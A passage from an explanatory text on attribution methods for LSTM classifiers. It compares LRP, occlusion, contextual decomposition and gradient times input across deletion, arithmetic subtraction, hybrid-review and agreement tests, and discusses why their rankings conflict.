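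Two networks that make the same predictions don't have to share an explanation either. Hao's two letter-order networks made the same prediction for every string but worked in different ways, so a method that describes the process should explain them differently. More worryingly, gradient-based heatmaps changed visibly between versions of Hao's counting network that differed by less than 0.001 in the amount each letter added.

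*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks (2022)* warns that a method can fail a randomisation test for reasons other than ignoring the weights. It notes that the original tests removed the signs from the scores, and that the same method can get very different results when the task or the model changes.

### Why the rankings conflict

The next table compares the LSTM results. The deletion figures are for the most relevant words in SST, and a dash means the study did not report the method.

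| Method | Deletion | Subtraction, step $b$ | Hybrid Yelp reviews | Agreement | Planted pair in SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, signal-take-all | 97 | −99.3 | 0.91 | 0.86 | – |
| Occlusion, one word | 96 | −69.0 | 0.74 | 0.86 | – |
| CD | 92 | −50.0 | – | – | – |
| Gradient times input | 66 | −98.8 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.92 |

CD did well on deletion but failed on subtraction, while gradient times input did the reverse. This is partly because deletion tests only the order of the scores, but subtraction also tests their sizes.

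Subtraction also suits gradient times input unusually well. The function $n_a - n_b$ has a slope of 1 for the first number and −1 for the second everywhere. If a network reproduces the function closely, its slopes must be roughly the same, and multiplying them by the inputs gives the right answer whatever happens inside the cell. A sentiment classifier's slopes are not constant, because its gates and activation functions saturate and a word's effect changes with its context. The near-perfect result on subtraction is therefore weak evidence of how the method performs on reviews. The weaker deletion result is more informative because it comes from a trained sentiment classifier.

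CD's failure is harder to dismiss, since the method can get both the sign and the size of a contribution wrong in a working LSTM. If saturated gates are the cause, the same could happen in a review wherever the classifier's gates saturate. But the SST classifier has 60 hidden units instead of one, and errors in individual cells may partly cancel or be too small to change which word ranks first. The good deletion result suggests CD usually finds the strongest words in that network, but it doesn't show that their scores are the right size.

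Occlusion's failure on the arithmetic sequences probably applies less to reviews, because reviews don't have a fixed number of sentiment words the way each sequence had two numbers. Redundancy is a bigger problem in reviews. Occlusion did much better on the hybrid Yelp reviews when it removed three words at a time, which suggests that removing one word often left enough similar evidence in place.

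Signal-take-all is the only method in the table with strong results on all four tests that included it. The deletion, hybrid-review and agreement tests all used networks with many memory cells, so its success does not depend on the one-cell case that suits it best. But none of these tests isolates words that act only through a gate. A planted "token in context" could do this if the context token opened a gate for the class token, but Bastings and colleagues did not include LRP. Running that test on a sentiment LSTM would show whether the missing moneybag problem is limited to one small game or also affects reviews.
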